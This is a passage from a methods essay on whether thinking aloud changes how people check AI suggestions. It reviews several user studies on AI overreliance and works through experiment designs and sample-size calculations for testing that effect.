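Researchers can't correct for this by assuming that think-aloud always makes effects look smaller.

Similar problems arise when researchers compare kinds of people. Van den Broek warns that a limitation of think-aloud can be confounded with the difference being studied. For example, good readers may also be better at expressing themselves, so their transcripts could show more thinking even if they thought no more than other readers. In a study of checking, experts might seem more careful than novices because they can name what they are checking.

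Interfaces meant to make people reflect are especially hard to test with think-aloud. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes four university students who thought aloud while using an editor that showed how closely their text resembled the AI's suggestions. One said the editor helped them be "mindful of my AI usage", but having to talk about their writing could have had the same effect.

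### A shortlisting study in which everyone thought aloud

Drosos and colleagues tested "provocations", short critiques that appear beside an AI's suggestions. Their 24 participants used a spreadsheet tool to shortlist either charities for grants or films for a family evening. The AI suggested criteria, such as how specific a charity's proposal was, and ranked the options by whichever criteria the participant applied. Half the participants also saw a critique of each criterion, for example that a detailed proposal doesn't guarantee success.

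Everyone shared the screen with a researcher over a video call, thought aloud about their actions and explained the final shortlist. The researchers found no statistically significant differences in several overall measures:

| Measure | With provocations | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of charity shortlists (1 = identical) | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Similarity of film shortlists | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Actions in the tool, whole group | 155 | 152 |
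| Score on an established reflection questionnaire | 3.31 | 3.59 |
| Score on a new questionnaire about reflection when using AI | 3.68 | 3.79 |
| Trust in the system | 5.29 | 5.04 |

The similarity figures and questionnaire scores are medians.

One explanation is that the study was too small. The researchers calculated that with 12 people in each group, they had a 47% chance of detecting even a large effect of 0.8 standard deviations. The effect would have had to be 1.2 standard deviations for the usual 80% chance. Drosos and colleagues also found that participants had trouble interpreting the questionnaires. In the charity task, two of the AI's criteria had no data behind them, and several participants treated this as a provocation, so the control group may have received some of the treatment.

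Thinking aloud could also have raised reflection in both groups. Participants without provocations gave an average of 4.08 out of 5 when asked whether they had considered that the AI could be wrong, which left little room for improvement. Those with provocations averaged significantly lower, at 3.08. The researchers suggest that people may have relied on the provocations instead of questioning the AI themselves. The difference may also be due to chance, because three of the 30 questions in the two reflection questionnaires showed a significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 1.5.

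The study had no silent groups, so it can't show whether think-aloud hid an effect, created one or made no difference. It also has no detection rate, because the researchers told participants there was no correct shortlist. Adding a silent group would have required different measures, because seven of the 12 kinds of event the researchers counted in the recordings were things participants said.

The recordings do show in detail how people responded to particular critiques. One participant lowered the importance of a film's review scores after wondering how many people had given them. Such comments show how a provocation can work in a session like this, but not how often it would work in silence.

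### An online experiment paired with think-aloud interviews

Ghosh and colleagues' experiment on cognitive forcing seems closer to a test of reactivity, because a large group worked alone and a small group thought aloud on some of the same writing tasks. But the groups differed in much more than whether they thought aloud.

| | Online experiment | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 214 | 12 |
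| Thinking aloud to a researcher | No | Yes |
| Versions of the interface each person used | One of four | Three |
| Tasks | Five, once each | Three, two of them repeated with each version |
| Planted errors | In three of the five tasks | In one of the three tasks |
| Pay per hour | £12.50 | £14 |

Participants also weren't randomly assigned to one study or the other. If the 12 interviewees had found more errors, it could have been because the researcher was present or because they saw the same faulty plan three times.

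In the interviews, the forcing questions seemed to make people look at the source material again, including some who had barely looked at it before. This is the kind of checking that matters here, and the questions may well have caused it. But participants also had to talk while a researcher waited for an answer, which gave them another reason to go back to the material. The online experiment can't easily show which was responsible because it scored people's written feedback, so someone who reread the source and missed the error got the same score as someone who never looked.

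The participants in the online experiment worked silently, but they still had reasons to check the AI's work. Everyone, including the control group, rated how ready the work was for use, then rated it again and wrote feedback on it, knowing that good feedback could earn a bonus. These requests may have increased checking in every group, which could have hidden part of the forcing questions' effect.

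The experiment's main result is also less certain than its summary suggests. People who answered questions about the AI's assumptions had the lowest rate of overreliance, but their rate differed significantly only from that of people who answered what-if questions, not from the control group's. In a further analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the questions about assumptions were associated with less accurate feedback than in the control group (odds ratio 0.45).

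The adjusted analysis may have coded accurate and inaccurate feedback the wrong way round. It associated tasks that contained errors with more accurate feedback, while the raw results showed less. It also ranked the groups in the reverse order of the raw results, although Ghosh and colleagues describe the two rankings as consistent. If the coding was reversed, the adjusted analysis would support the questions about assumptions. Until someone confirms this, the online result is an uncertain benchmark for judging what the interviews changed.

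### An experiment that could settle the question

A decisive experiment would randomly assign people to think aloud or work silently, and randomly give half of each group an intervention such as a warning. This creates four groups, or cells, as in the invented example above. Comparing silence with speech gives R, and the difference between the intervention's effect on people who think aloud and its effect on people who work silently gives the interaction.

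The test needs a task in which checking is optional. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), for example, participants answered questions with help from a randomly assigned warm or neutral chatbot and were free to consult other sources. The researchers note that earlier work measured the use of other sources only by asking people whether they had used any, which gave noisy results. Passive logs of searches, opened sources and time would be more precise, and researchers can collect them in all four cells.

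To isolate the effect of thinking aloud, researchers should have every participant work alone, with the same recording software and the same information about what it records. Instructions to the think-aloud groups should be plain and not ask for reasons. Researchers should leave confidence ratings until the end. To also measure the effect of an observer, they can add groups who work silently or think aloud while a researcher watches.

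In a test, the AI should be wrong about as often as it is in ordinary use. At an error rate of 5%, a participant who judges 20 answers will see one error on average. Planting more errors would give researchers more data on detection but could make participants suspicious. Researchers should also count how often people reject correct answers. One quiz experiment listed in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* did this by measuring sensitivity (how well people distinguish wrong answers from right ones) and response bias (how readily they reject answers in general).

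### How many people it would take

For one planted error per person, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = 7.85 × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (a − b)²

where a and b are the two detection rates. The figure 7.85 gives an 80% chance of finding a real difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level. To detect 40% against 50%,

n = 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.25) / 0.01 ≈ 385.

A comparison of speech with silence would therefore need about 770 people. Detecting an interaction of 10 points would take about 770 in each of the four cells, or 3,080 in total, because the interaction depends on four uncertain detection rates instead of two. Most think-aloud studies recruit far fewer people. But researchers would only need to check the 1,540 recordings to confirm that people had spoken and followed the instructions, not transcribe them.

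Checking is easier to measure than detection because every answer gives a person a chance to check. One person's decisions to check are not independent, since careful people tend to check many answers. If the correlation between two of a person's decisions is 0.3, 20 decisions provide as much information as about three independent ones. Detecting a rise in checking from 40% to 50% of answers would then take about 130 people per group, instead of the 385 needed if each person saw only one answer. An experiment of realistic size might therefore show whether thinking aloud changes checking but leave its effect on detection uncertain.

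If the experiment finds no significant difference, that won't prove thinking aloud is harmless. Before collecting data, researchers should decide the largest difference that would be too small to matter and publicly record (preregister) it as the equivalence margin. They can then claim equivalence if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within that margin.

With 385 people per group and detection rates of 45% and 44%, the 90% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −5 to +7 points. This would support equivalence within 10 points but not within 5. If both true rates are 40%, researchers need about 410 people per group for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 10 points, and about 1,640 for 5 points.

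A 10-point margin may be of little use. If the interventions under study typically raise detection by 10 to 15 points, a team could classify an instrument as harmless even though its effect is almost as large as theirs. Showing that the interaction is smaller than 5 points would take about 3,300 people in each cell. Few teams could recruit that many, so most might have to test equivalence on checking and accept more uncertainty about detection.

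### Cheaper designs

A team that can run only a small think-aloud study could randomly assign some participants to work silently. Comparing the two groups gives a direct but usually rough estimate of R. With 80 people thinking aloud, 20 working silently, and a detection rate near 40%, the 95% margin of error is about 24 percentage points in either direction, so only a very large effect would show up.

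Silent participants cost less because nobody has to moderate or transcribe their sessions, so the silent group can be larger. The cognitive forcing study had similarly unequal samples, of 214 and 12, but lacked the random assignment that would make the groups comparable. With 50 people thinking aloud, even 400 silent participants leave a margin of about 14 points, and adding more would barely reduce it. Instead, several teams could use the same tasks and instructions and combine their results.

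A study can use fewer people if everyone first works through a block of answers silently, half are then randomly assigned to think aloud in the next block, and the analysis adjusts for how much each person checked in the first. If checking in the two blocks correlates at 0.6, the required sample falls by about 36%, from 385 per group to about 246. However, the session takes longer, and people may be tired or more suspicious by the second block. The silent block has to come first because the effects of thinking aloud might persist. Drosos and colleagues gave each participant only one version of their tool for a similar reason, since people who had seen provocations might have stayed critical without them.

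Retrospective reports cued by a replay can't affect checking that has already happened, provided participants didn't know they would have to report. After the first report, participants may expect another, so researchers should wait until the last task is over. By then participants have forgotten some of their thoughts and may reconstruct others, as Russo and colleagues found. Watching a full replay also takes as long as the original session. The reports may help explain why someone skipped a source, but researchers should use the logs to establish whether she skipped it.

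With delayed consent, people don't know they are being studied while they work. Researchers record what people believe is an ordinary task, then explain the study and ask permission to use the data. Almog similarly told his Upwork workers about the research afterwards. An ethics committee has to approve this method, and researchers may have to delete private conversations they shouldn't have seen. The method can't measure the effect of thinking aloud, because asking people to do so would reveal the study.

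Some people will refuse to let researchers use their logs when they learn what happened. As with dropout, this can make the remaining participants look more careful than people in general, for example if those who rarely check are too embarrassed to agree. Researchers could report how many people refused, but without those people's logs they couldn't tell how much the refusals had changed the results.
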